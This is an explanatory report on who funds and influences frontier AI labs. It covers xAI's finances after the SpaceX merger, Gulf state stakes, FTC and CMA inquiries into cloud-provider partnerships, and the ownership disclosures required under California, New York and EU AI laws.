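SpaceX's AI division spent $12.7 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, up from $5.6 billion a year earlier, according to CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*. In the first quarter of 2026 it spent $7.7 billion, or 76 percent of SpaceX's total. The division had revenue of $818 million and an operating loss of $2.47 billion that quarter.

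Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* puts the division's 2025 loss at $6.4 billion, while Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto* puts it at $1.2 billion. Semafor appears to be using SpaceX's adjusted measure of profit, and such measures usually leave out depreciation, the yearly loss in value of equipment. Depreciation is one of an AI lab's largest costs because chips go out of date quickly, so the larger figure is the better guide to what the division costs to run. Both figures include the social network X, so neither shows how much xAI's research lab loses.

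Before the merger, xAI's investors and lenders had to cover its losses. Now part of them is covered by Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, which made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025. The offering raised another $75 billion from shareholders, and the US government supplies a fifth of SpaceX's revenue.

Musk's lab will also get much of its income from Anthropic, whose models compete with Grok. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for three years, or $45 billion in total, to use computing power at xAI's Colossus data centre in Tennessee. Each monthly payment is larger than the AI division's revenue for the entire first quarter.

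Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that a shareholder group, SOC Investment Group, complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission four days after the listing that SpaceX's prospectus had failed to mention the exodus of xAI's co-founders after the merger. The complaint seems fair, because a lab's prospects depend heavily on its senior researchers, and audited accounts don't show who has left.

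### What xAI says it is building

SpaceX describes Grok as part of its mission to advance humanity's understanding of the universe through "truth-seeking artificial intelligence". Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX as a whole also aims to make life multiplanetary and "extend the light of consciousness to the stars." These aims are as broad as Anthropic's stated purpose, and outsiders can learn little from them about xAI's plans.

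The prospectus describes more specific projects, including Macrohard, which is meant to create a software company run entirely by AI. SpaceX also expects to begin launching satellites that carry AI chips as early as 2028. Musk's pay gives him a reason to care about data centres in space, but he can vote the shares whether or not he meets the target, so it is weaker evidence of his aims than a bonus he could lose.

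The Anthropic contract is the most informative, because SpaceX is renting a great deal of its best computing power to a rival. A lab that wanted above all to build the most capable AI first would normally keep that power for itself. SpaceX may have had more chips than xAI could use, or needed the money. Either way, it now has a large business supplying computing power as well as a lab that uses it.

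### The Gulf stakes

Saudi Arabia's main AI company, Humain, invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before the merger. The PIF, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, backs Humain, which launched in May 2025. Verdict's *HUMAIN takes minority stake in xAI with $3bn investment* reports that the investment was part of a $20 billion funding round, so Humain supplied 15 percent of it.

Humain called itself a "significant minority shareholder", but the news site haqqin.az put its stake in SpaceX after the merger at 0.24 percent. That is $3 billion divided by the combined company's $1.25 trillion valuation in the merger, so the site probably calculated the figure rather than taking it from a shareholder list. If it is about right, and the shares carry one vote each, Humain has around 0.05 percent of the votes.

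The table shows the main state-linked stakes in the three labs.

| Investor | Lab | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI, now SpaceX | $3 billion in early 2026 |
| QIA (Qatar) | xAI, now SpaceX | Took part in the rounds of December 2024 and January 2026, amounts undisclosed |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | xAI, now SpaceX | Took part in the same two rounds, amounts undisclosed |
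| MGX | OpenAI | Helped to lead the March 2026 round, amount undisclosed |
| ATIC Third International (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic | 16,664,167 shares for $500 million in 2024 |
| QIA | Anthropic | Took part in rounds in 2025 and 2026, amounts undisclosed |
| MGX | Anthropic | Helped to lead a $30 billion round in February 2026, amount undisclosed |

Not all Saudi investment comes from the state. Kingdom Holding, Prince Alwaleed's listed investment company, also has a stake in SpaceX, which it revalued in June 2026, according to Zawya's *Saudi Kingdom Holding updates valuation of SpaceX stake*. The PIF owns about 17 percent of Kingdom Holding, so the state has only a small indirect interest in that stake.

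None of the labs has announced a board seat or a veto for a Gulf fund. SpaceX's list of directors includes nobody from a Gulf fund, and at OpenAI only the charity that controls the company can appoint directors. Private contracts could still give an investor access to information or the right of first refusal on later deals.

Humain, which owns a stake in xAI's parent, also agreed with xAI in November 2025 to build at least 500 megawatts of data centres in Saudi Arabia and to make Grok available there. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) reports that Humain is preparing for a possible listing. A Humain prospectus might reveal more about these contracts than SpaceX's did.

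### FTX's shares in Anthropic

The best-documented Gulf stake in an American lab is in Anthropic, and it became public through the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2021 and still held about 7.8 percent when its estate began selling the shares in early 2024, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. A court had to approve the sale, so the estate had to disclose the buyers and prices.

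The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* reports that the estate first sold 29.5 million shares, about two-thirds of its holding, to 24 buyers for $884 million. ATIC, which belongs to the Abu Dhabi government, bought more than half of them, which gave it roughly 3 percent of Anthropic. The price was $30 a share, based on the exact share count in Data Center Dynamics. The trading firm Jane Street was the second-largest buyer, at about $100 million, and funds managed by Fidelity also bought some. The estate sold the remaining third later that year.

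Saudi Arabia was not among the buyers. CNBC reported at the time that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi investors on national security grounds but accepted investors from Abu Dhabi. It also reported that the shares carried no voting rights, which limited any buyer's influence.

ATIC's $500 million went to FTX's creditors, not to Anthropic. Abu Dhabi gained a claim on Anthropic's future profits, but Anthropic did not come to depend on Abu Dhabi's money until a year later.

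### Amodei's memo

In a July 2025 message to staff that Wired obtained, Dario Amodei said Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes his admission that this would "enrich dictators". He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on, and that he was "not thrilled about it."

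Amodei had previously argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. In the memo, he tried to reconcile this with accepting Gulf investment. He still opposed building very large AI data centres in the Gulf, because a government could seize or misuse them, but he thought a financial stake would give that government much less power. Particle News' *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns* says Anthropic planned narrow, purely financial deals. Amodei estimated that more than $100 billion was available in the Middle East and thought Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without some of it.

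He also conceded the main objection, that investors who might pay for the next round could gain "soft power" and make it harder to refuse their other requests. He proposed to see how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to such requests, and to refuse any that investors made. Because the memo was a private message, it is good evidence of his reasoning, but it doesn't show whether investors made such requests or whether Anthropic refused them.

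### Chips for the Gulf

Since 2023, American companies have needed a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to any buyer in the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Qatar. Officials worried that the chips could end up in China, or that Chinese companies could use them remotely.

Much of this concern was about G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that wants American chips. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of the country's president. He also chairs MGX, a fund that invests in American labs.

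G42 used equipment from Huawei and owned shares in Chinese technology companies. In January 2024 the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting exports to G42. The company denied any connection with China's government or military. It had already begun to remove Chinese hardware, and it said in February that it had sold its Chinese investments, including a stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Two months later Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president joined its board.

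G42's break with China may have been narrower than it looked. Lunate, another Abu Dhabi fund that Tahnoon chairs, reportedly took over management of G42's China-focused fund. Removing Huawei equipment from G42's data centres addresses the risk that chips or data might leak through them, but moving investments to a sister fund does much less to end the Emirati leadership's ties with China.

In May 2025 Donald Trump visited Abu Dhabi and announced plans for an enormous AI campus there. G42 would build the first part and OpenAI would help operate it. The White House said that the UAE had committed to fund data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home, and to tighten its rules against diverting chips. In November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, on condition that they met strict security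 and reporting requirements. The government has not published the licences, so outsiders can't tell how inspectors would check compliance.

Investment in America was openly part of the UAE's bargain over chips, but the Saudi case is less explicit. TAG24's *Elon Musk's xAI scores massive investment from Saudi Arabia's Humain* notes that American officials cleared the chip sales in the same month that xAI and Humain announced their data centre. Humain announced its $3 billion investment three months later. This timing doesn't prove that the investment was made in exchange for the chips, but the data centre would have been worth little to either company without them.

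### The Trump family's crypto company

Trump's family helped found World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a firm backed by Tahnoon secretly agreed to buy 49 percent of the company for $500 million, the Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026. In the spring of 2025, MGX also used World Liberty's digital dollar to pay for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. The issuer of such a currency earns interest on the money that backs it. At 4 percent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as the holder kept the currency.

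World Liberty denied that the purchase had anything to do with chips and said that Trump had no part in it. The White House denied any conflict of interest. Trump said that he didn't know about the investment and that his sons handled the business.

The payments would have given Trump's family a financial reason to please Tahnoon while the government was deciding whether to allow chip sales to his company. That is a serious conflict of interest, even if nobody mentioned chips. The evidence that the payments bought the approval is weaker. Saudi Arabia's Humain received permission for the same number of chips on the same day, and no one has reported a Saudi stake in World Liberty. The comparison is imperfect because a Saudi developer has property deals with the Trump Organization. The administration had other reasons to approve the sales, including the promised investment and its wish to keep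 Huawei out of the region.

### Whether a passive stake gives influence

A lab that takes Gulf money can say that the investor has negligible voting power and no board seat. This is clearly true of SpaceX, where Musk would win a shareholder vote even if every Gulf fund opposed him.

A lab that is short of money also has to please potential investors, who have no votes yet. If its executives expect to ask a fund for another $5 billion next year, they may decide not to criticise the fund's government, even if the fund never threatens them. This is the "soft power" that Amodei described, and it can't be measured from a table of shareholders.

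A fund has more of this power when the lab would find it hard to replace. The Gulf funds were probably most important in 2025, when the labs were raising huge sums from a limited number of private investors. SpaceX and Anthropic have since gone public, so either could more easily do without a particular state fund. OpenAI has not listed, so it would find one harder to replace. The funds also face limits. Low oil prices have forced Saudi Arabia to rethink some of its largest projects, according to an AFP report in TAG24.

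Data centres create more lasting dependence than shares do. A fund that falls out with a lab can sell its stake, and the lab keeps working. If a lab runs its models in Abu Dhabi or Saudi Arabia, the government there controls the electricity and can change the law under which the lab operates. The US government also has power over these sites because it can refuse to license more chips. xAI and OpenAI have both joined such projects, so they have a reason to want the US to keep approving chip exports to the Gulf. Gulf governments may gain more from American labs' lobbying than from influencing how the labs train their models.

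The claim that passive stakes carry no influence is therefore too strong, though nobody has published evidence that a Gulf fund changed a decision at any of the three labs. Anthropic may be the best test. Amodei has continued to criticize chip sales to China since taking Gulf money, but Gulf governments have little reason to object to that. He would show more independence by publicly opposing a large chip sale to G42 while MGX was deciding whether to invest again.

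## Competition inquiries into Microsoft, Amazon and Google's stakes in AI labs

Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic. All three also rent computing power to the labs they fund and build AI models that compete with the labs' models. None has enough votes to control the lab it funds, so competition authorities have asked whether it could control the lab without them.

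The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can make companies hand over contracts and internal documents. The CMA found that Microsoft had a great deal of influence over OpenAI without a seat on its board. The FTC found that cloud companies were receiving confidential information about the labs' customers and finances. Neither authority decided whether the partnerships harmed competition, and both redacted much of the information they had gathered before publishing their findings.

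### Why a cloud company might not buy the whole lab

The simplest reason to buy a minority stake in a lab rather than the whole company is that the lab may not be for sale. OpenAI's charity and Anthropic's founders both wanted to stay in charge. A minority stake also limits the investor's losses and lets the lab keep selling its models through other cloud providers.

Buying non-voting shares can also attract less attention from regulators. American companies must notify the authorities before most large purchases of voting shares, but purchases of non-voting shares are generally exempt.

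The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) quotes internal documents about the investors' motives. One cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" to developing its own advanced models. Executives at one company agreed that it made no sense to pay for generative AI twice, through the partner and in-house. At least some of the companies also recognised that the investor might later buy the lab outright.

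### How the money comes back

Suppose a cloud company pays $1 billion for a tenth of a lab, and the lab promises to spend $800 million of that on the company's cloud services. Providing those services costs the company $500 million in chips, electricity and staff, so it makes a $300 million profit on the contract. The table compares the cloud company with an ordinary investor who buys the same shares.

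| Million dollars | Ordinary investor | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the shares | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Profit on the lab's cloud spending | 0 | 300 |
| Loss if the shares become worthless | 1,000 | 700 |
| Gain if the shares triple in value | 2,000 | 2,300 |

The cloud company also reports $800 million of sales that it funded itself. The lab can announce that it has raised $1 billion, but it can choose how to spend only $200 million of it.

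A cloud company loses its advantage as an investor if it is short of chips. If another customer would have paid $800 million for the same computing power, the cloud company would have made the $300 million anyway, so the stake cost it the full $1 billion. Cloud companies were very short of AI chips in 2023 and 2024, when they made many of these deals.

Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, and Anthropic reportedly promised to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. The FTC found documents from several companies that linked their investments to their cloud contracts, although one cloud company had said publicly that the two were separate decisions. In these documents, one company listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership, and another noted that it could resell the equipment or use it internally if its partner ran out of money.

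Circular funding now accounts for a smaller share of the labs' spending. By November 2026, Anthropic had promised to spend $110 billion with Amazon, almost 14 times the $8 billion Amazon had invested by early 2025, though Amazon may have invested more since.

### What the FTC learned from its orders

In January 2024, the FTC sent compulsory orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. FTC staff published their report a year later.

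Its figures for the size of the deals came from the press and company announcements, not from the documents.

| Publicly reported terms, January 2025 | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Lab's promised cloud spending | "Billions" | At least $4 billion | At least $3 billion |
| Investor's votes | Not disclosed | None | None |

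The documents confirmed that investors in more than one partnership received a share of the lab's revenue. Such an investor could therefore profit from a rise in the lab's value, from its sales and from its spending on the investor's cloud services.

The documents also showed ways to influence a lab without voting. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the lab, and at least one required advance notice of important decisions. In at least one, the lab could not release a new model on its own before putting it on the investor's cloud, nor could it offer customers a much better model directly.

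Microsoft was also OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and built a supercomputer for OpenAI's sole use. Leaving a cloud provider is slow even when a contract allows it. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later.

Cloud companies also got information about the labs that other investors and rivals did not. At least one could see how many customers its partner had, and one received weekly revenue trends. One called its partnership a "crystal ball" for predicting what computing equipment AI would need. At least one had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. American labs have accused DeepSeek of training on their models' outputs without permission.

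### The commissioners' disagreement

The report gives these details in its description of the partnerships. In a separate part, FTC staff set out how the partnerships might harm competition, for example by making it harder for labs to change cloud providers or by leaving less computing power for other developers. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said the report showed how partnerships can lock labs in, deprive start-ups of what they need and reveal sensitive information.

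In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, Ferguson supported publishing the report but objected to this part. He argued that a quick study of three deals could not support broad conclusions about the industry, or even about the deals themselves. He told readers to skip the section or "read it with tremendous skepticism". He became FTC chairman days later.

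He was right that the study couldn't show harm. The staff had conceded this, having collected no evidence from the rest of the market. The section is still worth reading because it also contains facts from the documents. In 2023, for example, one cloud company wrote that it was unable to serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing power. This is evidence of a shortage, but it doesn't prove that the partnerships caused it.

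### The British test of material influence

The CMA had the narrower task of deciding whether each partnership counted as a merger. British law recognises three levels of control. The highest is a controlling interest, which usually means a majority of the votes. The next is de facto control, the ability to decide a company's commercial policy in practice. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect that policy significantly without deciding it.

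An investor may have material influence over a lab if, for example, it can stop the lab from selling its models through a rival cloud. It probably has de facto control if it can choose the lab's whole sales strategy.

An investor can gain material influence through contracts as well as through votes or board seats. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA had for years tested the limits of material influence on minority shareholdings, and that the AI cases let it consider contracts. The main question is whether a lab depends so heavily on one supplier of computing, customers or money that it has to take that supplier's wishes into account.

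The CMA can review a deal that gives a company influence over a lab only if the lab's UK turnover is above a threshold or the two companies together supply at least 25 percent of some product or service in the UK. It normally has four months to act, counted from the deal or from when it learns the important facts, whichever is later.

| Partnership | Decision | Did the investor have material influence? | Why the CMA closed the case |
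|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral, a French lab | 2024 | No | Not a merger |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Not decided | Anthropic was too small in the UK |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No | Not a merger |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Yes, since 2019 | Influence had not become control |

The CMA did treat one deal as a merger even though no company was taken over. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an American AI lab, and licensed its technology. According to Linklaters' *The rise of 'intelligent' partnerships* (2024), the CMA gave considerable weight to the core team taking its expertise to Microsoft. It cleared the deal because Inflection did little business in Britain.

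The CMA decided the Amazon case entirely on size. Its *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Anthropic's UK turnover was below the £70 million threshold then in force, and that the two companies did not together supply 25 percent or more of any product or service. CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include Amazon, had argued that such a share was implausible because the CMA itself had counted over 300 competing developers of large AI models. The number of competitors is weak evidence by itself, since 300 small ones could share a tenth of a market, but the CMA reached the same conclusion after collecting data from other companies.

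### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

The CMA began looking at Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, after Sam Altman's brief dismissal. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him. The CMA wanted to know whether this showed that Microsoft now controlled OpenAI.

In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA concluded from internal documents that Microsoft was influential in the events surrounding Altman's dismissal and return but did not drive them. Microsoft got less than an hour's notice before the public announcement of the dismissal. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but nearly all of OpenAI's staff had also threatened to leave. Microsoft gave its views on the new board only through Altman, and they were not decisive.

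The companies' accounts changed with their interests. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence over it. By September 2024, when OpenAI was planning a restructuring that Microsoft could affect, it said Microsoft had a hold over five "critical inputs". Microsoft admitted that it had had material influence since 2019. The admission carried little risk for Microsoft, because the CMA had run out of time to review influence acquired that long ago and could act only if it had grown into control.

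The CMA decided that Microsoft had not gained de facto control of OpenAI. Microsoft could put pressure on OpenAI through its money, computing power and rights to OpenAI's technology. In 2023, for example, OpenAI talked to Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with another company because that company made competing software, and the collaboration didn't go ahead. But OpenAI also found new investors and sometimes acted against Microsoft's interests.

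The timing of the CMA's decision probably helped Microsoft. In January 2025, two months before the decision, Microsoft and OpenAI loosened Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing. The CMA said it had given particular weight to recent changes that made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft. It didn't say how it would have decided a year earlier, but the case that Microsoft controlled OpenAI was clearly stronger then.

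The case also shows a weakness in the law. The CMA did not investigate in 2019 because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in Britain, and by the time OpenAI had become important, it was too late to investigate. A large company can therefore gain influence over a small lab without a review and keep that influence as the lab grows, provided the company does not take control.

### How a search case revealed Google's stake

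The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) states that Google held non-voting shares and had no right to appoint a director. It omits the size of the stake because the CMA deleted the percentage at the companies' request.

The size of Google's stake in Anthropic became public less than three months later through a different case. An American court had ruled that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, and the Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies. In March 2025 The New York Times reported from legal filings that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic and could own no more than 15 percent. Google had no votes, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings. That month, the Justice Department dropped its demand for a sale.

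In October 2022, Google signed a side letter (a private agreement that added to the main contract) that gave it the right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA learned of these rights only in April 2024, during its inquiry into Amazon. It decided that they did not amount to material influence, partly because other investors had the same or similar rights.

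### What the authorities deleted

The inquiries made public several facts that the companies had not announced. For example, the CMA disclosed in a footnote that Microsoft had the right to appoint a director of OpenAI's charity under the 2019 and 2021 agreements but never used it.

Many other facts are still hidden. The CMA redacted how much of Anthropic's computing came from each cloud provider, which would be the best single measure of Anthropic's dependence on them. It also redacted OpenAI's description of Microsoft's hold over its critical inputs. The FTC removed the companies' names from most of its examples, so readers often can't tell whether a restriction applied to OpenAI or Anthropic.

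The CMA redacted the size of Microsoft's 2021 investment in OpenAI, but it published the amounts for 2019 ($1 billion) and 2023 ($10 billion) and a total of $13 billion for all three. The 2021 investment must therefore have been about $2 billion.

In Amazon's case, the CMA let slip in its *Summary of phase 1 decision* that Amazon had the right to hear first about any potential change of control at Anthropic, so that it could make a counteroffer. The CMA redacted this detail from the full decision, which it published a few weeks later. The right would not have let Amazon block a sale, but it could have discouraged other buyers, who would have known that Amazon might outbid them.

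### Investors in rival labs

When the FTC did its study, each of the three cloud companies had backed either OpenAI or Anthropic. By late 2026 Amazon had invested in both labs, and Microsoft, an OpenAI investor, had bought Anthropic shares in the private placement. Nvidia had also invested in both labs, and MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund, had invested in both and in xAI.

This makes each lab less dependent on one backer, which was the CMA's main concern about OpenAI. But it also gives investors less reason to want the labs to compete hard. If an investor owns 10 percent of each of two labs, and one lab cuts its prices to win business from the other, the investor gains on one stake, loses on the other, and may lose overall because prices have fallen.

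The concern is weaker for Microsoft. It owns about 24 percent of OpenAI, so if its Anthropic stake were 1 percent, every $100 of profit that moved from OpenAI to Anthropic would cost Microsoft $23. The new investors also have few votes they could use to discourage price cuts.

Access to confidential information is probably the bigger risk. A cloud company that sees both labs' sales and computing plans could use them to improve its own models, or let one lab learn about the other. The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI gives Amazon the kind of information that cloud companies were getting from their partners in 2024.

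Anthropic is almost certainly no longer too small for a British review. If just 1 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from the UK, that would be $163 million, above even the current £100 million threshold. A new investment could also give the CMA another four months to act, but only if it gave the investor new or greater influence. A small non-voting stake would not normally do that.

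## Disclosure laws for AI developers and what they leave out

Competition authorities can make a lab hand over its contracts, but only after they open an inquiry. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to disclose information routinely. Most of the required disclosures concern dangerous capabilities and accidents. Only New York's law makes labs name their owners, and it applies only to labs that already have large revenues.

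### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). That much computation would take about 70 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek used in its cost estimate, it would cost about $140 million.

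Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a model when releasing it and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models inside the company. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

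A developer doesn't have to disclose its shareholders, lenders, voting rights or business plans. The framework must describe internal governance, but only the practices that ensure the company follows the framework, so a lab could comply without saying who appoints its directors.

SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities, which gives officials a source of information besides the lab's own reports. An employee might reveal a reckless plan, but is less likely to name a hidden investor under this protection, because an investor's identity is rarely a danger to public safety in itself.

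### What New York asks about owners

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. Its size thresholds are the same as California's, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident. New York also requires large frontier developers to register. Under the section of the law in New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer that is privately held must give the state:

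- its business names, its main address and the address of each New York office;
- a list of everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of it;
- a list of everyone who used to own that much, going back five years;
- three people whom officials can contact.

A publicly traded company, or a lab with a publicly traded parent, has to name only those who own 50 percent or more.

Hochul announced in September that registration would begin in November, as Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports. The portal opened on 10 November, but labs have until the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 to register, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Labs must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. A new 5 percent shareholder would presumably count as a material change.

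OpenAI has the most to reveal, because it is large and still unlisted. It would have to name the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft, and almost certainly SoftBank, whose shares were worth about $80 billion in March, or 9 percent of the company. Amazon's stake could be above or below the 5 percent threshold. The five-year rule could also require OpenAI to name early investors who have since sold shares or been diluted by later funding rounds. If Anthropic had not listed, it would have had to name FTX, which held more than 5 percent until 2024.

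The Act doesn't define "beneficially own" or "interest", which matters for companies such as Anthropic and SpaceX, where votes and profits are divided differently. If "interest" means a share of the profits, neither company may have to name anyone, because Anthropic's Founder LLC has no claim on profits and Elon Musk owns only about 40 percent of SpaceX. That would be odd but not very harmful, since both companies' prospectuses already explain who holds the votes. The uncertainty is more serious for an unlisted lab, which could leave out a founder with 4 percent of the shares and most of the votes. The state could fix this in its regulations or registration form, because the Act lets officials ask for further information.

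The public may be able to see some of these ownership lists. The state must publish the names of registered developers, without contact details, but the Act doesn't say whether it will also publish their owners. The full text from the New York State Senate exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from freedom-of-information requests, but not ownership lists. A journalist could therefore request OpenAI's list, though OpenAI might object under New York's general exemption for business information whose release would seriously help competitors.

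The fine for failing to register, or failing to correct false information, is $1,000 a day. In March, OpenAI took in that much revenue in under two seconds. The attorney general, Letitia James, may also be able to use the Act's larger fines, because they apply when a large developer fails to "transmit" a required document. Those fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that a state spokesperson would not explain how New York would act against companies that don't register. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that James announced a unit to enforce the Act on 17 November and was still hiring for it.

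Even a lab that registers properly can leave out much of what outsiders want to know. It doesn't have to disclose a cloud company that lends it billions of dollars without taking shares, or private agreements about votes, vetoes or board seats. It may also be able to name an investment partnership without naming the people behind it, since the Act accepts "persons or entities".

### The European Union's rules

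The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the European market. Their duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. They must keep technical documents ready for the Commission's AI Office and publish a summary of their training data. If a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold, the law presumes that it poses "systemic risk", whatever the company's revenue. The company must then notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

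A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how companies can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The code's standard form covers a model's legal provider, release date, computing power and energy use, but not the provider's shareholders. In the safety chapter, "ownership" refers to managers' responsibility for each risk within a company.

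The code comes closer than either American law to making labs disclose their plans. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to estimate, where they can, when they will have a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any they have built so far. They send the estimate to the AI Office but can leave it out of their published summaries. Officials there may therefore have forecasts of dangerous capabilities from labs whose ownership they have never asked about.

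| What a large developer must disclose | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | No | Yes, to the state | No |
| Lenders and other funders without shares | No | No | No |
| Votes, vetoes and board rights | No | Unclear | No |
| Plans | No | No | Forecasts of risk, if it signed the code |
| Threshold for the strictest duties | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Same as California | 10²⁵ operations |
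| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of world revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Only the European fines would be big enough to matter to a large lab. A company with $24 billion in yearly revenue could have to pay $720 million.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, left the company in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In its founding statement, the new company promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI far more capable than people, and said it would sell nothing until it had built one. It has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv.

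Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in September 2024 from investors that included Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, DST Global and SV Angel. In April 2025 the press reported that it had raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, in a round led by the investment firm Greenoaks. Reuters reported that Alphabet and Nvidia had also invested. Daniel Gross left for Meta that summer, and Ilya Sutskever became chief executive.

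In a podcast interview in November 2025, Sutskever said the company had raised $3 billion and might not go straight to superintelligence. He explained that development could take longer than he had expected, and that he saw value in letting the public use powerful AI before it became superintelligent. Outsiders learned of this change of plan at one of the world's most valuable start-ups because he chose to mention it in the interview.

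California's law would apply to Safe Superintelligence if the company has started training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It could afford to, since $3 billion would pay for about 20 such runs at $140 million each. It would then have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it would not have to publish anything about a model it never released. The state's fines also apply only to large developers, which are defined by revenue, so a lab with no sales is exempt from them however much money it has raised.

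The $500 million test includes the revenue of affiliates, which the American laws define as companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controller with it. Alphabet, a shareholder in Safe Superintelligence, earns far more than $500 million, but its revenue would count only if it controlled the company. New York would therefore need to know who controls Safe Superintelligence before it could decide whether the company must disclose its owners.

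The original version of New York's law might have covered Safe Superintelligence. It defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that replacing this test with a revenue test narrowed the group of large developers. Under either test, the law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it would not cover a secret model that Safe Superintelligence trained in California and Israel. The EU's rules would not apply either until the company was preparing to offer a model in the EU.

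The revenue test also takes effect late, because the laws count the previous calendar year's revenue. Suppose Safe Superintelligence released a superintelligent AI in January 2028 and earned $10 billion from it by December. The company would not become a large developer until January 2029, so outsiders could check its owners only about a year after the information was most useful.

Even then, registration would not reveal all its investors. At a $32 billion valuation, a 5 percent stake costs $1.6 billion, so an investor who bought only in the 2025 round would have had to supply four-fifths of it to reach the threshold. The list would probably show the founders and perhaps one or two of the earliest investors, but not Alphabet or Nvidia, unless they paid far more than anyone has reported.

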